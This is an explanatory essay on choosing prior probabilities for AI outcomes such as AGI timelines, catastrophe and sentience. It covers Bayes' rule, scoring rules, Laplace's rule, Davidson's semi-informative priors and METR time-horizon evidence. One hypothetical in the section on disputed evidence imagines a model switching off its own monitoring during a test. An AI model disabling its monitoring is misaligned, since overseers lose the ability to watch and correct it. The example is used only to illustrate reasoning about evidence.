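# Setting prior probabilities for AI outcomes under deep uncertainty, and how much weight high-stakes possibilities deserve

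## What a prior probability is and why AI outcomes make it hard to choose

A prior probability, or prior, is a person's degree of belief in a claim before taking a given body of evidence into account. Their degree of belief after weighing that evidence is the posterior. Philosophers call any degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Insurers and weather forecasters can base their priors on long records. People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence mostly cannot, because they are concerned with events that have no precedent, such as the arrival of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work), a catastrophe caused by AI, or the creation of a machine that can suffer. They still have to decide how much money, research and regulation to devote to each possibility, which depends partly on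 how probable they think it is.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Most of the work on such priors is Bayesian, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the two requirements that most Bayesians share. Credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, should sum to 1. And on learning something new, a person should drop to zero every possibility that the evidence excludes and scale up the rest in proportion. Bayes' rule follows. Its handiest form uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a credence of 0.2 becomes odds of 1 to 4:

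posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) works through an example from American mortality figures. Of the 275 million Americans alive on January 1, 2000, about 2.4 million died that year, so the prior probability that a randomly chosen one of them died is 0.0087, or odds of about 1 to 114. Suppose we then learn that the person was at least 75 years old. About 57% of those who died were that old, against 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is roughly 10. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 11, a probability of 8.2%. Even though the evidence was about ten times as probable if the person had died, the person very probably survived, because the prior was so low.

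Nobody argues about that example, since public records supply every number in it. Without such records people start from different priors, and how much this matters depends on the evidence that comes afterwards:

| Prior credence | Posterior, likelihood ratio 2 | Posterior, likelihood ratio 100 | Posterior, likelihood ratio 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 18% | 92% | 99.9% |
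| 1% | 2% | 50% | 99% |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 brings three people who began far apart to practically the same view, while a ratio of 2 leaves them disagreeing almost as much as before. Likelihood ratios multiply, so fourteen pieces of evidence with a ratio of 2 each could together outweigh the single strong piece, but only if they are independent. Fourteen news stories about the same test result count as one piece of evidence.

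Disputed evidence is worse than weak evidence because it can move people who share a prior in opposite directions. Suppose two people both put 10% on the claim that humans will lose control of advanced AI, and a laboratory then reports that a model switched off its own monitoring during a test. The first person thinks the report is three times as probable if the claim is true. The second thinks it is three times as probable if the claim is false, because laboratories catch and publish such faults mainly when control is going well. Both do the arithmetic correctly, but the first moves to 25% and the second to 3.6%, a difference of a factor of seven.

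Bayesians have a partial answer in the merging-of-opinions theorems. These show that, under certain starting conditions, two people who update correctly must be certain that their credences will converge as their shared evidence grows without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that convergence may take too long, and that the two people's certainty that it will happen doesn't guarantee that it will. Shaffer (2008), in *Bayesianism, Convergence and Social Epistemology*, adds that members of real scientific communities often differ significantly in their beliefs, and argues that this undermines the appeal to convergence. The time limit is the more pressing difficulty for AI, because a government that must decide on a safety law this year cannot wait for opinions to merge.

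So the choice of prior needs some defence of its own, and philosophers call the search for rules about it the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that is internally consistent. Objective Bayesians also ask for freedom from bias, which they usually take to mean spreading credence evenly unless there is a reason not to. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, recommends working backward: settle first what it would be reasonable to believe after seeing various kinds of evidence, then accept only priors that lead there. Someone who would still give AGI a fair chance after another twenty years without it, for instance, cannot consistently start from a prior that would have collapsed by then. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human.)

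The best-known attempt to set a prior for AGI is Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimated the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 using only the time, researchers and computing power that had gone into AI since 1956, and the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. The central estimate was about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18% for other inputs that Davidson found plausible. The range is wide because the years of failure are weak evidence, so the result can depend heavily on the starting assumptions. As a rough illustration, if the chance of success were 1 in 100 each year, 64 years without AGI would have a probability of 53%; if it were 1 in 1,000, the probability would be 94%. The second probability is only 1.8 times the first, which is too small a difference to decide between two hypotheses that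 differ tenfold. Davidson concludes that anyone whose prior for 2036 is below about 5% must be relying on an expectation, formed before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. Davidson's estimates are priors in the strict sense because they leave out evidence about what AI systems can do, and a reader who has that evidence should update on it.

### Deep uncertainty

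Another difficulty, besides the weak record, is that equal probabilities can respond differently to evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes. One urn holds five white balls and five black, and a second holds ten balls in an unknown mixture of white and black. A person asked for the probability of drawing white might well say 0.5 for both. If they then draw a white ball from each urn and put it back, their probability for the first urn stays at 0.5. Their probability for the second should rise to 0.7 if they began by treating all eleven possible mixtures as equally probable.

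The first urn is a case of ordinary risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. For the second, the probabilities are unknown, but everybody agrees that the urn contains ten balls of two colours. Planners use the term deep uncertainty when people lack even that sort of agreement. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies the term where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that relates the main forces in a system, the probability distributions for its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. *Deep uncertainty*, a set of course notes, puts storm surges with very long records near the low end of a scale of uncertainty, and the future price of carbon in the middle, where expert judgment has to fill in the model. It puts the long-term impact of AI on society and the economy at the high end.

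RAND recommends looking for policies that do tolerably well across many futures, instead of predicting first and acting afterwards. Others keep probabilities but allow a credence to be a range rather than a single number. Both approaches require someone to judge which futures are plausible enough to include, which raises many of the same difficulties as choosing a prior.

Prior probabilities for AI outcomes are hard to choose partly because there are no repeated cases to count. An airline can count flights and crashes, but nobody has a record of past superintelligences. An agreed mechanism could make up for some of this, as it does in engineering, where a designer can estimate the failure rate of an unbuilt plant from the failure rates of its pumps and valves. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain why this method is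 mostly unavailable for AI. Developers fit a modern AI model's billions or trillions of free variables to data instead of assembling it from parts they designed and understand, so they have no complete blueprint from which to work out what it will do in a new setting. Outside researchers often cannot even inspect the model's internal values. Touzet and colleagues expect this ignorance to last as long as developers build AI this way, but they also argue that carefully built scenarios, running from the source of a danger to the harm, can reduce it.

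Claims about AI sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, are harder to check than forecasts of AGI. We will know by January 2037 whether AGI arrived by 2036, barring disputes about the definition, but there is no accepted test for whether a particular AI system is sentient. A system's own descriptions of pain are the most obvious evidence, but they are weak. A model trained on human writing could describe pain fluently whether or not it felt any, so the likelihood ratio of such a description may be close to 1.

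### Fixing the outcome first

A prior has to be assigned to a definite proposition, and "AI goes badly" is too vague. A forecaster has to specify the event, the threshold at which it counts as having happened, and the date.

Small changes in any of these can change the probability. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than the human. Dropping the cost condition could not delay AGI, so the probability of AGI by any given date would stay the same or rise. Moving the date from 2036 to 2100 raises Davidson's central estimate from 8% to 20%.

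Catastrophe needs an even more careful definition. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, the organisers separated human extinction from the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as Ezra Karger explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Nearly every path to extinction would involve the second outcome, so a forecaster who gives extinction the higher probability has made a mistake. A slow decline that killed a tenth of humanity over three decades would not count as the second outcome, because it would exceed the five-year limit. A follow-up project in 2023 brought together eleven people sceptical of AI risk and eleven concerned about it. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, also refers to a broader bad outcome that includes declines in population and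 very low self-reported well-being as well as extinction. Two people who both say "10%" may therefore be predicting different outcomes. Forecasters may also disagree about which deaths to attribute to AI. If terrorists use a chatbot to design a virus, one forecaster might attribute the deaths to AI and another to biology.

"AGI by 2036", "AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100" and "this system is sentient" therefore need three separate priors, each based on different evidence. For AGI, the history of ambitious technologies is relevant. For mass death, a forecaster needs the record of past disasters and some view of what very capable AI would do. For sentience, the forecaster has mostly theories of mind to draw on. That claim is about a system that already exists, so the forecaster has to specify the system and the capacity rather than a date. Consciousness, for example, is the capacity for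 any experience at all, which is broader than sentience, so its probability should be at least as high. A high probability for one of the three claims doesn't imply a high probability for the others, because AGI could arrive and harm nobody, and a system well short of AGI could conceivably be sentient.

### Scoring rules

Once the proposition is definite, a forecaster can give it a probability, but may have reasons to report a number that differs from what they believe. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* cites research on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found that governors tended to report forecasts close to the previous consensus, while other members tended to report forecasts far from it.

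A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating their true credence. The two most common rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, are both strictly proper. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

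It takes one line of algebra to see why the Brier score rewards candour. If the forecaster's true credence is q, the expected penalty for stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right does not depend on what the forecaster says, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 8% and says 8% expects a penalty of 0.074; saying 50% to sound balanced raises it to 0.25. By contrast, a rule that gives forecasters a reward equal to the probability they assigned to the actual outcome encourages exaggeration, because someone who believes 8% expects 0.85 from saying so and 0.92 from saying zero. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and warn against it despite its intuitive appeal.

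The two proper rules differ most at small probabilities, where AI catastrophe forecasts tend to fall. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of an online forecasting text, notes that the logarithmic rule is more sensitive in this range. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier penalties are 0.98 and 0.9998, almost the same. Their logarithmic scores (using natural logarithms) are −4.6 and −9.2, and a forecast of zero would score minus infinity. A forecaster who wants to distinguish rare events from nearly impossible ones therefore has reason to prefer the logarithmic rule.

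Neither rule works in every setting. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* notes that both assume forecasters are risk neutral, meaning that they maximise their expected score. Someone who wants to win a tournament may do better by gambling on an extreme number. Both rules also need a known outcome to score a forecast. If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to reward those who predicted it. Many people who make forecasts for 2100 will die before then, and a credence about sentience may never be scored. A proper scoring rule still defines the honest answer to such questions, but it gives forecasters little incentive to report it.

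### Probability and attention

Neither formula includes how bad the event would be. A forecaster who believes that an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance, but says 10% because the subject is so grave, gets a worse expected score, by the same amount as if they had overstated a 1% chance of rain as 10%.

Severity comes in after the probability has been estimated. Touzet and colleagues define AI risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the severity of its outcome, in line with the international safety standard they cite, and a planner needs both. A 1% chance of a million deaths gives 10,000 expected deaths, while a 60% chance of 100 deaths gives 60. The planner may reasonably give the first danger far more attention while thinking it far less probable. But if a worried adviser has already raised the 1% to 10% because of the stakes, the planner will calculate 100,000 expected deaths and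 count the severity twice. How much attention an outcome deserves is therefore a separate question from how probable it is, and anyone who thinks high stakes should raise the probability itself has to explain why this is not double counting.

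## Starting from ignorance and a record of no success so far

The oldest rule for setting a prior is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. It works well for a die, which has six similar faces. Superintelligence has no such natural set of outcomes, so forecasters have to choose their own list of possibilities, and the answer depends on the list. If the options are "superintelligence by 2100" and "not by 2100", each gets 1/2. Splitting the first option into "before 2050" and "from 2050 to 2100" makes three options with 1/3 each, which raises the probability of superintelligence by 2100 to 2/3.

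The two lists give different probabilities, although nobody learned anything between writing them. Philosophers call this flaw partition dependence, a partition being a list of options that do not overlap and leave nothing out. A forecaster who gives each option equal probability can reach almost any number by changing the list. Listing every year from 2027 to 2100 separately, plus "later or never", gives the event a 74/75 chance of happening by 2100, or nearly 99%. Keeping "by 2100" as one option and splitting "later or never" into nine gives it a 1/10 chance.

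A defender of the principle can answer that it applies only when our evidence doesn't favor any option over the others, and that some of these lists were obviously chosen to produce a particular answer. That is fair, but we still don't know which list is right. Periods of equal length seem natural, but AI researchers get more done in some decades than in others. Equal amounts of research or computing power might be better units, and they would give different answers.

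### What maximum entropy and Jeffreys priors repair

The method of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes championed, extends indifference to people who know a little. Entropy here measures how evenly someone has spread their probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Jaynes advised choosing the most even spread of probability that agrees with what one knows, a method called maximum entropy. Suppose a forecaster trusts an argument that superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by 2100, and knows nothing else about the date. On the three-option list, maximum entropy gives 10% to each of the two periods before 2100 and 80% to "later or never". So the method can use partial knowledge, which plain indifference cannot. But the result still depends on which options are listed. The period from 2050 to 2100 gets the same 10% as the period before 2050, although it is more than twice as long.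 The forecaster also has to get the 20% from another source.

Suppose AGI has a fixed but unknown chance p of arriving each year, and a forecaster tries to express ignorance by spreading their belief evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. The average wait for a success is 1/p years, so the forecaster has put half their belief on an average wait of less than two years. Harold Jeffreys found a formula that leads to the same beliefs whichever scale one starts from, such as the yearly chance or the average wait. For repeated attempts that either succeed or fail, the formula makes the weight on each value of p proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which favours values near 0 and near 1. The forecaster still has to decide what counts as one attempt and whether the attempts share a fixed chance.

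### Leaving room for what nobody has described

All these methods spread probability over possibilities that somebody has already listed. Such lists are often incomplete, so a careful Bayesian may reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has described yet. The outcomes "AGI by 2036" and "no AGI by 2036" need no reserve because they cover every case. Explanations do need one, so a forecaster with three theories of how AI will develop should give them a total probability below 1.

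A record of past cases can help us estimate how much probability to reserve for possibilities missing from our list. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out that the chance of the next case being of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of cases. If a laboratory had logged 40 failures of its AI systems, and six had causes that appeared only once, it would reserve about 6/40, or 15%, for the next failure having a cause not on its list. We have no such log for theories of AI progress, so the size of the reserve there is a judgment.

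When evidence arrives, the forecaster must make a second judgment, because Bayes' rule also requires a probability for that evidence under the catch-all. Suppose a forecaster gives three theories 30% each and the catch-all 10%, then sees something to which all three theories gave a probability of only 1%. If the evidence would have a 20% probability under the unknown theory, the catch-all rises to 69%. If it would have a 5% probability, the catch-all rises to 36%. Nobody can calculate which figure is right, because the theory is unknown. But a catch-all that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so even a few percent is much safer than none.

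### Laplace's rule of succession

We know at least that researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956 and have not succeeded. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied a problem of the same form. He asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The fraction of past days on which the sun rose is a poor estimate, because it gives 100% after just three days.

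Laplace assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally probable at the start. For AGI, let a trial be one year of research. If p were known, the probability of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives

P(first n fail) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

The probability that the next m trials fail too, given that the first n did, is P(first n + m fail) divided by P(first n fail):

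P(next m fail, given n failures) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After n trials without a success, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next trial. This is the fraction of successes we would get if we added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

In a 2021 report on AGI timelines, Davidson starts from this rule and counts 64 years of failure by the end of 2020. Under the rule, the chance of 16 more years of failure is 65/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

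The rule gives implausibly high probabilities at the start of the record. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. A person applying it in 1956 would have expected AGI within a year with probability 50%, within ten years with probability 91%, and by the end of 2020 with probability 98%. But people already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

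Partition dependence also arises here, because the result depends on the length of a trial. Davidson points out that two-year trials give 83% for the first decade instead of 91%, and one-month trials give 99%. The Jeffreys prior is less extreme, but it still gives a 50% chance of success in the first trial and 82% within ten years. For 2021 to 2036, it gives 11% and Laplace's rule gives 20%, a nearly twofold difference between two priors that are both meant to assume nothing.

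Sixty-four years of failure have only partly corrected the bad start. Under Laplace's rule, that record is the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. But a sensible person in 1956 already had another reason for doubt, which is that such projects are usually slow. Including that reason in the initial prior also lowers the forecast for 2036.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's remedy was to introduce semi-informative priors, a method that generalizes Laplace's rule by letting the forecaster set four inputs. The start time is the point before which failure is only weak evidence, and the trial definition sets what counts as one attempt. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt, and the number of virtual successes controls how fast repeated failure lowers the estimate. Laplace's rule is the special case with a start in 1956, trials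 of one year, a first-trial probability of 1/2 and one virtual success.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(N + n/v)

Davidson chose v by asking which updates look reasonable. Someone might start with a 1/100 chance of success per year and then see 50 years of failure. With v = 0.1, their estimate drops to 1/600, which seems too far, since 50 failures are not very surprising at 1/100 a year. With v = 10, it drops only to 1/105, and only to 1/110 after a century of failure. Davidson preferred v = 1, which gives 1/150 after 50 years, and considered anything from 0.5 to 1 reasonable.

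With v = 1 the probability of at least one success in the next m trials takes a simple form:

P(success in next m, given n failures) = m/(N − 1 + n + m)

It also makes a first-trial probability of 1/N easy to interpret, because there is an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. Somebody who picks 1/300 would have given even odds in 1956 on AGI by 2255.

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input. Davidson constrained it with four reference classes, sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. For catastrophe, the relevant cases would be disasters instead of inventions. He thought the most relevant class was ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. A list of 11 successes had a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failed projects, Davidson's conservative reading was a 25% chance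 of success within a century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. An optimistic reading gave 1/50, and a floor of 3% within a century gave 1/3000.

The other classes mostly set upper limits. Technologies that transform work and society are rare. Davidson assumed there had been two in history, spread them according to the pace of technological progress, and derived a ceiling of 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures had the best data but least resembled building AGI. Their chance of being solved in any year was about 1 in 170. Davidson used the last class, technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, to check that the method did not predict too many breakthroughs at once.

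From all this Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. He called every one of the arguments fairly weak and thought that people could reasonably differ from the figures by a factor of three or more. The formula shows how much is at stake in that choice:

| First-trial probability | AGI by end of 2020, as seen in 1956 | AGI by end of 2036, as seen at end of 2020 | AGI by end of 2036, as seen at end of 2026 |
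|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 57% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 39% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 18% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Someone who starts with a probability of 1/1000 did not expect AGI by 2020, so its absence hardly changes their estimate. For the same reason, the other inputs make little difference when the starting probability is low. At 1/300, halving the number of virtual successes lowers the 2020 figure from 4.2% to 3.6%, and moving the start date to 2000, when a brain's worth of computing power first became affordable, raises it to 4.8%.

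### Counting trials in research or computing power

A calendar year is a crude unit for a trial, because far more AI research was done in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. Under this definition, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 involves as many trials as going from 100,000 to 200,000, which suits someone who cannot estimate even to the nearest factor of ten how much work AGI needs.

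He set the first-trial probability in the new unit so that a field growing at a typical rate would get the same forecast as before. He took the typical rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. AI was growing faster, with the number of peer-reviewed AI papers rising by about 11% a year for two decades. More trials therefore fit into each year, which raised the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

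The version based on computing power counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson needed to convert increases in computation into equivalent increases in research. Researchers at OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That saving was equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computation, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. He therefore treated five doublings of computation as worth one doubling of research, which gave a probability of about 10% for 2036.

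He then gave half the weight to the assumption that AGI was impossible until developers could afford enough computation to run a human brain for two weeks. Starting the count later excludes most of the years of failure, which raised the estimate to 15%.

The computing version also requires a forecast of spending. Davidson's conservative case was $100 million for the largest training run by 2036, and his aggressive case was $100 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so the conservative case was out of date within two years. Faster spending brings trials forward, which raises the chance, as estimated beforehand, of AGI by a given date. But it also means that more of those trials have already failed.

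### Putting weights on the rules

Davidson had no decisive argument for any one of the three versions, so he averaged them. His central case gave initial weights of 30% each to calendar years, researcher-years and computation, and 10% to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. With those weights, the average of 4%, 8%, 15% and 0% for the impossibility hypothesis is 8.1%. Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that made 64 years of failure more probable, and the final figure is about 8%.

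The low estimate of 1% comes from a first-trial probability of 1/1000, with no weight on computation and 20% on impossibility. The high estimate of 18% comes from a first-trial probability of 1/100, with 40% each on researchers and computation and most of the weight on a start in 2000. Davidson says he set all these weights by intuition.

Once the hypothesis that AGI is impossible is included, a less optimistic starting probability can lead to a more optimistic forecast, which surprises most people and counts heavily against Laplace's rule. Suppose someone in 1956 gives 20% to impossibility and 80% to Laplace's rule. The rule gave 64 failures in a row a probability of only 1/65, so those failures raise the probability of impossibility to 94% and lower the probability of AGI by 2036 to about 1%. If they replace Laplace's starting probability of 1/2 with 1/100, impossibility rises only to 29%,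 and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 6%, because the failures are then much weaker evidence that AGI is impossible.

### Objections to the method

Most disputes about the method are about which reference classes to use. Reviewers of the report proposed several other classes, including hard business problems and what Davidson calls crazy-hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. If AGI belongs with those ambitions, 1/300 is far too high. But the reviewers' list also includes flying to the moon, which people achieved once a serious field of engineering worked on it. Davidson likewise argues against a tiny first-trial probability for AGI because a well-funded scientific field is trying to build it and experts regard it as feasible in principle.

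A related argument is that people have always wanted to automate their work, so the count of failures should begin long before 1956. Starting in 5000 BC and counting every year equally reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. But little work in the Bronze Age could count as an attempt at AGI, so those years should get less weight. When Davidson weighted each year by a measure of technological progress, the period before 1956 was equivalent to 139 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was then 3.1%, not far below the original 4.2%.

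Davidson devotes an appendix to the worry that the method assigns too much probability to crazy events. Anyone can name an astonishing technology that does not exist yet, and the method will give it a few percent chance of arriving in the coming decade. Applied to enough such technologies, the method would predict that astonishing ones arrive regularly.

Davidson used the class of technologies under development in 2020 to check for this. He supposed that scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them should arrive in ten years. If each project had AI's record of 64 failed years, Laplace's rule would give 1.3 successes in the next decade, which clearly fails the test. A first-trial probability of 1/100, the top of Davidson's range, gives about 0.6, which is borderline, and his central value of 1/300 gives about 0.3, which passes.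 He put little weight on the exact numbers because it is hard to say which projects belong among the ten. The test does show that the method can be used only for goals that a serious field is pursuing, not for every idea in science fiction.

Others object to modeling AGI development as repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) describes the framework as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, attempts that each have the same chance of success. Building AGI hardly fits that model, because it presumably takes many steps, and nobody could have finished them all in 1957.

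Davidson agreed that the assumption is false and tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Those models gave much lower probabilities in the early years, but after a few decades their probabilities were within a factor of two of the simple model's. This is because they don't specify how many steps remained in 2020, so the field might have been only one step away.

### The prior six years later

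Take the calendar version with a first-trial probability of 1/300. At the end of 2020 there were 64 failures behind and 16 years ahead, so the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 was

16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379 = 4.2%

If 2026 ends without AGI, there will be 70 failures behind and 10 years ahead:

10/(299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379 = 2.6%

The chance for any single year drops only slightly, from 1/364 to 1/370. Nearly all of the fall in the overall chance comes from having six fewer years in which to succeed.

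A fall of more than a third is correct for the person Davidson imagined, who has been isolated since 1956 and is told each year only the size of the effort and that it has not yet succeeded. It will seem perverse to anyone who has followed AI since 2020. In 2021, Davidson listed the method's high near-term probabilities as a weakness, because the method ignored how far the best AI systems of the day fell short of AGI. By 2026, the evidence that the method ignored suggested that these probabilities were too low.

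Much of that evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on November 20 that horizons on largely software tasks were now doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models managed about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

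If the prior is 8%, or odds of 8 to 92, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability to 21%, and a ratio of 10 raises it to 47%. These ratios are illustrations, and nobody has measured the true one.

The 8% is itself six years old. In the calendar version, six more years of "not yet" have a likelihood ratio of about 0.6 for the claim that AGI arrives by 2036, and applying the same discount to 8% brings it to roughly 5%. The choice of starting point then matters about as much as the choice of ratio:

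| Starting probability of AGI by 2036 | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 10 | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Davidson, end of 2020) | 21% | 47% | 11.5 |
| 5% (the same, discounted to end of 2026) | 14% | 34% | 19 |
| 2.6% (calendar version, end of 2026) | 7.5% | 21% | 37 |

### How to defend a likelihood ratio

No probability can exceed 1, so a likelihood ratio of 10 requires METR's results to have had a probability of 10% or less if AGI will not arrive by the end of 2036. A ratio of 3 might come from a probability of 60% if AGI will arrive by then and 20% if it will not. Most people who expect AGI by 2036 would also have expected something like METR's results along the way, so the disagreement is mainly about how likely models were to reach 27-hour software tasks by 2026 if AGI will not arrive by the end of 2036.

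Those who think that few worlds like ours would go ten more years without AGI can point to AI's growing role in its own development. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports the findings of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress might require AI to speed up researchers' own work about tenfold. If such gains compound, it is hard to picture a world that reaches this point and then goes ten more years without AGI.

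But that evidence is hard to turn into a number. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations.

The opposing case is that software tasks are a special kind of work. When a computer can check the answer, developers can train a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Long horizons on such tasks might therefore be common even if AGI is far off. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AGI as Davidson defines it has to do such hard-to-score work too, although Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score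 tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-work horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put them only about 18 months behind. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If the two kinds of horizon keep growing at different rates, METR's results are much weaker evidence about AGI, and the likelihood ratio should be closer to 1.

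Errors in the measurements matter less than this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that large equals about four months of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked. The growth since March 2025 lies above that range, where difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs.

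A likelihood ratio is easier to defend when the forecasts were written down in advance, because nobody can adjust them to fit the result. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled that the arguments for very fast progress had pointed to horizons of perhaps 8 hours by August 2025, but models had not come close. He concluded that progress was faster than its historical rate but not much faster, which gives the very-fast hypothesis a likelihood ratio below 1.

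In January, Cotra's median forecast was that METR's time horizon measure would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to her January median, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

This makes it harder to say how much METR's results should change someone's probability of AGI. A person who shared Cotra's forecast in January, and had based their probability on it, learned little from METR's 27-hour result in November. Someone starting from Davidson's prior should count the whole trend, because the likelihood ratio has to cover exactly the evidence that the prior left out.

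On METR's results alone, a likelihood ratio of 3 is easier to defend than one of 10. A ratio of 3 is compatible with a fifth of the worlds without AGI by 2036 producing such results, and Naam's figures suggest what those worlds might look like. If the ratio is 10, at most a tenth of them would produce such results, and anyone defending it has to explain why AI would so rarely succeed at checkable tasks without also succeeding at the rest.

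Other evidence could push the ratio higher, but much of it overlaps. The time horizons, the speed-up at Anthropic and the experts' forecasts of when AGI will arrive all reflect the progress of largely the same models, so they are far from independent. If each deserved a ratio of 3, multiplying them as though they were independent would give 27 and raise a prior of 5% to 59%. Someone who counts them together should stay much closer to 14%, the result of a single ratio of 3.

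## Choosing base rates and weighing the case for the status quo

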